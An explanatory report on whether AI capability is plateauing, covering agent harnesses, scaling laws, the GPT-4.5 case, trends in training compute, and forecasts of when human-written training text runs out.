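# Whether AI models are plateauing, and whether progress is moving into the software around them

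## What a plateau would mean, and what a harness is

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and that, after further training, can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Since the late 2010s, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals have improved them largely by using bigger networks, more data and more computing power, or "compute". Critics have argued since at least 2022 that this method would stop producing improvements, and the argument spread widely in late 2024. People have since added two other arguments. One is that most of the remaining gains will come from the ordinary software around a model. The other is that models will become a commodity, meaning that buyers will treat rival products as interchangeable and sellers will have to compete on price. People often make all three arguments together, but they rest on different evidence,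 and a person can consistently accept one and reject the rest.

### One task, step by step

Here, a model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers called weights that stop changing once training ends. It takes in text or images and outputs text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The software that does those things for it is the harness, which many engineers call a "scaffold". An agent is a model and a harness used together for a task with many steps.

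Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, follows a small job from start to finish. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains code, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code works correctly. The harness sends the request to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are the operations the model can request. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the code and test files, and the harness returns their contents. The next reply contains an edit and a request to run the tests again, and this time all three pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in a sentence and requests no tool, so the harness stops and gives the result to the programmer.

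Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same division of labour in OpenAI's coding agent. Every reply from the model is either a final message or a request for a tool. After each request, the harness appends the tool's output to everything that came before and queries the model again. The text therefore keeps growing, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear as a result. For example, if a programmer starts by ruling out changes to the login page, that rule may be missing from the text the model receives a few hours later. Anthropic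 recommends keeping such rules in a separate file, which the harness includes in every query.

The harness also sets limits on the agent. For example, a user can cap the number of turns. With a cap of two, the agent in the example would have stopped before it edited anything, and the programmer would have had no repair, even with the same model and task.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, C, U and T, that operate on a state *s* (the history, the files, the remaining budget). C builds the context *c* = C(*s*), from which the model produces an action *a*. U carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state, and the cycle repeats until T ends it. The model only chooses *a*, so an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and a single result can't show how much the model contributed.

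Commercial harnesses contain much more than this loop. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, lists written instructions, isolated environments for running code, helper agents, automatic checks and logs. He also quotes a slogan from the engineer Viv Trivedy: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." This definition is convenient but very broad. Letting an agent make twice as many attempts counts as a change of harness, although it mostly gives the agent more compute.

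### Three places to spend compute

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model, for instance to reason longer before answering. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that trades time and cost for depth of reasoning. Agents use a lot of inference compute even without longer reasoning, since each tool call leads to another query over a longer history.

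Progress can slow in one of these places without slowing in the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent longtime critic of the industry's reliance on scale, wrote in Fortune (2025) that adding compute and data no longer brought the massive returns it once had. But he granted that extra computing time when a model is used would help for a while, at least on some kinds of problems.

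### Four claims that share a word

Someone who says AI has plateaued may mean that each added unit of compute now improves models less than the one before, that capability has stopped rising, that newer models are no more useful than older ones for that person's own work, or that gains now come mainly from harnesses, the software around the models.

Diminishing returns are the least controversial of these. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If, for example, a model's score on a test rose by 10 points each time its developer multiplied compute by ten, and the developer did so every year, the score would rise by 10 points a year.

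| Year | Compute (units) | Score | Points gained per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 80 | 0.011 |

Between the first year and the third, the return on an added unit falls a hundredfold. The score goes up by 10 points every year regardless. Plotted against compute on an ordinary scale, these results look like a curve going flat; plotted against the calendar, they form a straight line. If the developer merely doubled compute each year, the gain would shrink to about 3 points a year, and if the developer stopped adding compute it would be zero, with no change at all in how the technology responds to compute. Whether capability levels off therefore depends on how long money, chips, electricity and data can keep growing, as well as on the shape of the curve. (The example leaves out better training methods, which raise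 what a unit of compute buys.)

Scores can also level off because a test has become too easy. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that older question-and-answer tests have become increasingly saturated. The leading models already get nearly everything right, so a better model can hardly score higher. Showing that capability has stopped rising requires tasks that are still hard for the models.

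A single user's experience is weaker evidence still. Somebody who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may have noticed no improvement in two years, even if models have improved quickly at other tasks. Impressions of a sudden leap need the same caution. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released in the last weeks of 2025, were only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet seemed to cross "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became feasible. These impressions could both be accurate. Dan McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, notes that an agent which gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. If the figure for each step rises to 99%, the agent will complete the task about 82% of the time. A user with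 one-step tasks could easily miss the change from 95% to 99%, while a user with 20-step tasks would see the success rate more than double. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents often do recover, as when a failed test prompts another edit, so the calculation shows how small improvements can compound but can't be used to predict how a particular product will perform.

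The claim that gains now come mainly from harnesses is about the cause of progress, which is hard to identify when harnesses and models change at the same time. Many engineers felt that agents became much more useful around Christmas 2025. McAteer quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), who recalled that the harness, the later stages of training and the pretrained models had all changed in that period. Kaiser could not say which had made the difference.

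An experiment can keep the model the same and vary the harness. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. They found that the harness, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. That share is substantial, but it describes differences among products available at one moment, while the claim that progress is moving into the harness is about change over time. A proper test would run old and new models in old and new harnesses and compare how much each replacement added. If true, the claim would mean only that agents' improvement has a different source, which is no evidence of a plateau in what they can do.

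### The separate claim about money

The rate of progress does not determine who earns the money. If several firms sell models of about the same quality, customers can switch freely and competition pushes the price towards the cost of supply. The profit then goes to somebody else, perhaps the chip makers or the firms that build products on top of the models. This could happen while models improve quickly, provided that they all improve together. Progress could also stop altogether and leave one firm with a comfortable lead and high prices.

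Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, makes the commercial case for the harness. He cites a University of California, Berkeley study in which GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less to run in a harness named Pi than in Claude Code, while none of 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a statistically significant difference in quality. Tunguz then imagines two startups bidding for the same $250,000 contract. Because of what each has built around the model, one keeps 38% of the revenue after direct costs and the other keeps 75%. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in startups that can earn such margins. In his argument, the harness saves money without improving the answers. The lack of significant differences does not prove that the harnesses were equally good, but the study does not support the view that capability now comes from harnesses. People use the phrase "the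 harness matters" for both the claim about savings and the claim about capability.

### Who holds which view

Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that scaling language models alone would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities), and that developers would need to add symbolic tools, meaning conventional programs with explicit rules. Readers have often taken it as a forecast that AI would stop improving, but Marcus has since replied that it was not about revenue or the upper limits of AI. On Marcus's reading, a good harness supports the essay's argument. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus makes this case about Claude Code, attributing its success to rule-based code rather than scale.

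Altman's best-known reply to talk of limits is a November 2024 post that reads, in full, "there is no wall". Three months later he published the essay with the logarithm in it. Both men accept that returns diminish, though they sound as if they contradict each other. They disagree about whether the present approach will still reach AGI with more spending.

In September 2026, the California startup accelerator Y Combinator held a session called "Why the Harness Matters More Than the Model", which featured a harness named Prime Agent. According to *Harness Engineering*, a reading list that grew out of the session, Prime Agent raised a score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5% with the model's weights unchanged. Huxiu's *YC最新判断* (2026), a Chinese account of the same event, reports that Prime Agent scored 95.5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but 25.7% with another model, Terra.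 Changing the model moved the score by about 70 points, compared with about 65 for changing the harness, so these results give little reason to rank one above the other.

Some engineers expect the harness to shrink as models learn to do its work. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) quotes two who hold this view: Noam Brown of OpenAI and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and describes it as the thinnest possible wrapper over the model. Osmani disagrees, arguing that better models make some parts of a harness redundant but also bring harder tasks within reach, which need new parts. Latent Space fairly remarks that people on each side tend to sell what they praise, whether harnesses or models, though Anthropic and OpenAI now sell both.

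### What each case tests

Ten cases bear on these claims. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the supply of human-written text test whether pretraining yields less per unit of compute or data than it did, and the rise of reasoning models tests the same for RL. The time horizons measured by the research organisation METR, meaning the length of task that an AI completes half the time, test whether capability is still rising. Three cases test how much of a result is due to the harness: the two scores of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a pair of experiments that crossed models with harnesses, and the parts of Claude Code that newer models have made unnecessary. The claim about money rests on the price of open-weight models, on Anthropic's accounts, and on Cursor, a coding product whose maker buys models from other firms. No case directly tests whether newer models have stopped helping a particular user. Open-weight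 prices come closest, because they show what last year's capability costs today for a customer who needs nothing more.

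## GPT-4.5 and the returns to larger pretraining runs

### From Orion to GPT-4.5

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by making pretraining bigger, and critics often cite the result as proof that this method has reached its limits. The doubts began before the release, when the news site The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly, and that the next one, which staff called Orion, had gained much less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. According to leaks summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion handled language better than GPT-4 but did not consistently beat it at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, which made the modest final result look worse.

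Within days Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival laboratory, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The remark mattered because he had been among the earliest and firmest believers in scale. That December he predicted in a talk that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models a hundred times bigger would be different, but that scale alone would not transform everything.

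On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5, and that it would be OpenAI's last model that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Kahn's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) reports, citing two former employees, that the company originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o, its standard chat model, and with o3-mini, a small "reasoning" model trained with RL to write out its steps.

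| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

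GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by a lot on some of them, but it lost badly to a much smaller model in mathematics and bug-fixing, the areas most people in the field were watching. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote that "everything is a little bit better", though not in ways that were easy to point to. OpenAI seemed unsure how to present the model. The technical document that OpenAI (2025) published alongside it stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", and the company deleted the line within hours.

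GPT-4.5's high price made its shortcomings harder to accept. Developers paid $75 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $150 per million it produced, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That was 30 times GPT-4o's price for input and 15 times its price for output. On the day of release, OpenAI warned that it might not keep offering the model to developers, and about six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw it. Developers lost access in July 2025, and OpenAI directed them to GPT-4.1, a far cheaper model that it described as similar or better at many tasks.

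### What scaling laws predict

Whether GPT-4.5 was a failure depends on what OpenAI should have expected from a bigger run. Researchers make such forecasts with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many smaller runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

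L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

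Hoffmann and colleagues put a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with ten times the compute who splits the increase evenly can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The network term then falls by about 32%, because 3.16^0.34 is about 1.48, and the data term falls by about 28%, because 3.16^0.28 is about 1.38. E doesn't change. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the underlying data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own estimates of a and b are about 0.35 and 0.37, which would cut both terms by roughly a third.

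The gains from more compute look tiny in absolute terms. Chinchilla, the model named in the title of Besiroglu's paper, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is E. The predicted loss is 1.92 with ten times the compute, 1.89 with a hundred times, and 1.86 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about two thirds as much as the one before.

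Returns to pretraining have diminished from the start, even in the years when scaling seemed very successful. A disappointing large model is evidence of a change only if its loss was higher than scaling laws predicted, or if the same drop in loss now adds less ability than it used to.

The Orion leaks look less dramatic against this background. By the estimates of tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4 took about 80 times the compute of GPT-3, whereas GPT-4.5 took about ten times that of GPT-4. Counted in tenfold steps, the second jump was about half as long as the first, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. The story about the first quarter of training is also roughly what the formula implies. The rest of a run adds data but leaves the size of the network alone, and quadrupling D cuts only the data term, by about 40%. (The formula describes finished runs,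 so applying it partway through one is an approximation.)

### From lower loss to ability

OpenAI did not publish its forecast for Orion. The Decoder reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after the release that the model matched what the company expected from another order of magnitude of compute, and called it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Chen also defended the name, saying that a half-step in compute had produced a half-step in version number. He had little room to say otherwise in launch week, and his statements do not fit well with the former employees' account that the model was meant to be GPT-5 and was demoted.

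Better evidence arrived in late 2026. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered in December with Anthropic's own losses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, sets several OpenAI models' losses beside their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

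| Model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

(OpenAI measures loss with its own code, so its values are not on the same scale as Chinchilla's or Anthropic's.)

GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run worked as intended, lowering loss and raising the index score 10 points above GPT-4o's. But o1, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o, scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no change in pretraining loss. Its gain came from RL and the longer reasoning that RL produced.

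These figures don't settle whether 10 points was a fair return on the extra compute. For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI found that among models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training), scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times tmychow's figure for GPT-4, and GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵, as Epoch AI estimates, then GPT-4.5 should have scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o. It scored 18 points higher. Some of the extra gain presumably came from better data and better late-stage training, since OpenAI had learned a good deal between the two models.

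tmychow tried to remove such differences by using a single family of models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and trained with similar methods. tmychow fitted a line through their compute and test scores, extended it to GPT-4.5's presumed compute, and found the model on the line or somewhat above it. Both tests lean on the claim that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI has only hinted at. Chen's "order of magnitude" combined computing power with efficiency gains, so the raw increase may have been smaller.

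Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this can't serve as a check because Epoch seems to have inferred it from the model's test scores. If the true figure was 2.5 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5 scored only as well as a model with a quarter of its compute, judged against the more efficient models Epoch used for its fit. Epoch's method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as five, so a fourfold gap could be noise. Outsiders can conclude at most that GPT-4.5 was near the trend and that nobody has shown it to be clearly below.

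### Why it disappointed

Marcus took the February announcement as confirmation that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, written before the model was released, Marcus inferred from the name change that Orion had never met the expectations that scaling laws implied. After the release, Marcus called it "a nothing burger". The loss figures are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument, since pretraining would not have produced a 10-point rise if it had stopped yielding gains. The name change is also poor evidence of a shortfall, because scaling laws don't predict which product name a model will merit. Marcus had a stronger case against the idea that a model's performance follows simply from its parameter count and the amount of training data. The formula predicts loss, but how much a lower loss improves usefulness has to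 be measured and varies by task. GPT-4.5's extra compute helped much less with proofs than with obscure facts.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that pretraining still worked but had become poor value. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it (in its illustration, $200 million against $2 million). New RL methods then let developers reach the same overall performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, or $20 million plus the same $2 million. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by test. But even a three- or fourfold saving would have made GPT-4.5 look like a poor investment, and a smaller model is also cheaper to run. This account explains well why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it was better than GPT-4o, since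 serving it used chips that could do more elsewhere.

The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-4.5, which lacked the later training its rivals had. OpenAI said at launch that models like it would become stronger foundations for reasoning and for agents. The mathematics score fits this explanation. GPT-4.5 got 36.7% without working through the problems in writing, four times GPT-4o's score, and RL had lifted other models much further from weaker starting points. Anthropic's models show how much later training can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to oaoage, yet their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, as large a rise as OpenAI got from its whole jump in pretraining.

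The value argument and the missing-training argument are compatible, and both are probably right. They differ on how good GPT-4.5 would have been with full reasoning training, which outsiders could not observe because OpenAI released no such version. Epoch AI's explanation is that RL on such a large model would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic led in coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster". Claude 3.6 was not a reasoning model either, so the lack of reasoning training can't fully explain why GPT-4.5 did worse.

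### Training compute after GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that its training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. No earlier GPT generation had used less training compute than its predecessor. This comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was moving compute into experiments and away from a single huge run. Other developers showed a similar pattern, and most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Models became much more capable over that period, and larger training runs can explain only a small part of the improvement.

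A shortage of chips was part of the reason. OpenAI used to multiply training compute by a hundred each generation, so the next full step after GPT-4 would have been a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have tied up at least 200,000 of them and probably far more. The company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch predicted that the pause would end once RL had grown expensive too and new data centres had opened, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

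It seems to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's Aidan Clark said that its pretraining had used more than 100,000 chips at a new site in Texas (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* names pretraining among the "big bets" behind the model. OpenAI did not say how many operations the training took, but the number can be roughly estimated. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and each can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. The length of the run and the efficiency are assumptions, so the real total could easily be half or double that.

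| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from chips and duration |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI; ten times GPT-4 in tmychow |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI |
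| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | perhaps 8 × 10²⁶ | calculation above |

Anthropic's row is the surprising one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of those it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That ceiling is less than five times GPT-4's total. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, according to a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public hints. Single-run totals can also mislead when a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, since the smaller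 model's total excludes the compute used for the larger one.

Even with those allowances, better methods clearly account for much of the progress that critics and enthusiasts attribute to size. Grok 4 is further evidence of this. It was the largest run known to Epoch AI, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that its maker, xAI, had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

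Pretraining has kept improving. In the curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published, loss falls over time at both companies, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 is well below its predecessors. This rules out a plateau in pretraining up to late 2026. The curves don't show how much additional compute lowers loss, because they plot loss against the date, and the decline combines the effects of bigger runs, cleaner data and better training methods. The effect of pretraining compute is also hard to isolate at Google. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's own trend in October 2026, Google credited organisational investment and extra compute in general, which includes RL as well as pretraining, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

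In November 2026, a team at OpenAI led by Wang (not the Wang of the medical-harness study) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. GPT-4.5 was a bet on this ability, but in early 2025 customers could get more for their money from a small model that wrote out its reasoning. Models that need fewer written steps are cheaper and faster to run, so a gain that looked like poor value then can pay for itself once developers apply RL on top of it.

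## The supply of human-written training text

A bigger pretraining run normally needs more text as well as more chips, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Researchers at Epoch AI tried to predict when it would run out well before Sutskever remarked that there is only one internet. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would be using all high-quality text by 2024. When Villalobos and colleagues revised the paper in June 2024, they moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance that text would run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text, so "running out" means only that one run already uses all the suitable text and the next cannot use a larger set.

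### How the forecast works

The estimate of supply uses Google's index as a proxy for the public web. The index holds about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median, from a simulation of the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion. The 95% range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because nobody outside Google knows the page count.

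Villalobos and colleagues then adjust for quality and repetition. From experiments with filters, they judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without harming the model. Because a model can learn from the same text more than once, they also multiply the supply by three to five. Multiplying 510 trillion tokens by middle values of 20% and four gives about 400 trillion "effective" tokens. In their summary, they give the figure as 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

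On the demand side, the training sets of about 80 language models had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. A second projection derives the size of the set from training compute C:

D = √(20C/6)

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a model makes the best use of its compute when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The forecast averages the two projections, and in it demand for text meets supply in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

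The date moved by four years between versions because the supply estimate grew. In 2022 the team counted only about 10 trillion tokens of good text, half of it from books, papers and similar collections. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text during training did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

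### The forecast with 2026 figures

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, discloses enough to redo the sum. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version of that model trained on 33 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion in 2024, so between these two models the set grew about 1.5-fold a year, far less than 2.4-fold. If a set of D tokens grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock of S tokens after ln(S/D) / ln(g) years. Counting from mid-2026 with D at 33 trillion gives these dates:

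| Effective stock | Growth of 1.5× a year | Growth of 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | early 2029 | late 2027 |
| 300 trillion tokens | late 2031 | early 2029 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | late 2034 | mid-2030 |

A tenfold error in the stock would move the date by only about three years or less at the faster rate, and by almost six at the slower rate. Even 1.5-fold growth may be faster than recent growth, because Alibaba's Qwen3 had already used about 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and some sets disclosed since then are smaller: *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion.

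OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their sets, but the compute formula gives a rough idea. If GPT-6 Astra took about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the best-sized set for it would have been around 52 trillion tokens, a sixth of the central stock estimate. Compute would have to grow about sixtyfold to reach the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the forecast, which takes three years at fourfold growth a year. That also points to 2029. (Developers often use more text than the formula recommends, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and this would bring the date forward.)

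The filtering assumption has held up well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, another developer of open-weight models, prepared its web text. Reflection started with 111 trillion tokens of English text and processed other languages separately. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion tokens, simple rules cut that to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers trained to recognise good writing cut it to 9.7 trillion. That is 18% of the deduplicated text, close to the middle of the 10–40% range. But more than half of the starting text was near-duplicates. If Google's index is as repetitive, the forecast overstates the stock by a factor of two, because it applies a percentage meant for deduplicated text to a total that still contains copies. Halving the stock brings every date in the table forward, by about ten months in the fast column and twenty in the slow one.

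Website owners have also been restricting access to their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in a single year, new restrictions on crawlers closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Losing a quarter of the stock would make training text run out only a few months sooner. The bigger effect is that it lowers the quality of the remaining text, because the sites that block crawlers tend to be well maintained.

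Some languages will run short of human-written training text much sooner than English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese government plans to build national AI data sets by 2028.

### Repeating text

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that up to four passes through the data were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text. Later passes added less and less.

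Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline directly. They trained models once on different amounts of fresh text, and then trained others R times on a fixed amount U. For each repeated run they looked up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss, U_eq. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (RU − U)

which is 1 if repetition is as good as new text and 0 if it is worthless. With two passes, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after four or five passes in models that saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models that saw 300. Some heavily repeated runs finished with a higher loss than a single pass would have given, so repetition can do active harm.

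These results support the multiplier in the forecast. It follows from the definition of η that R passes are worth 1 + η(R − 1) times the original text. If η is one half, five passes are worth three times the text and ten passes are worth five and a half times. The experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are an extrapolation.

Commercial developers are still well inside the safe range. Reflection trained its model on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.7 passes. The average was 2.3 passes for code, 2.1 for science and mathematics, and 1.5 for English web pages. When Reflection tested how much of its filtered English text to keep, small models did best on the top 15% by quality, repeated often, while larger ones did best on the top 30%. It kept 45% for the final run and repeated the best parts most.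 A developer that discards some text while repeating other text has enough text overall but is short of good text. Larger runs need more text, so they have to use more of the lower-quality material.

Much heavier repetition may become practical with different training methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard settings, extra passes and extra parameters both eventually made the model worse, because it fitted the quirks of its small sample. They then raised weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards a floor of 3.43. Training many 300-million-parameter models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the floor to 3.34, and to 3.27 with settings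 tuned for averaging. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of larger models and averaging. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

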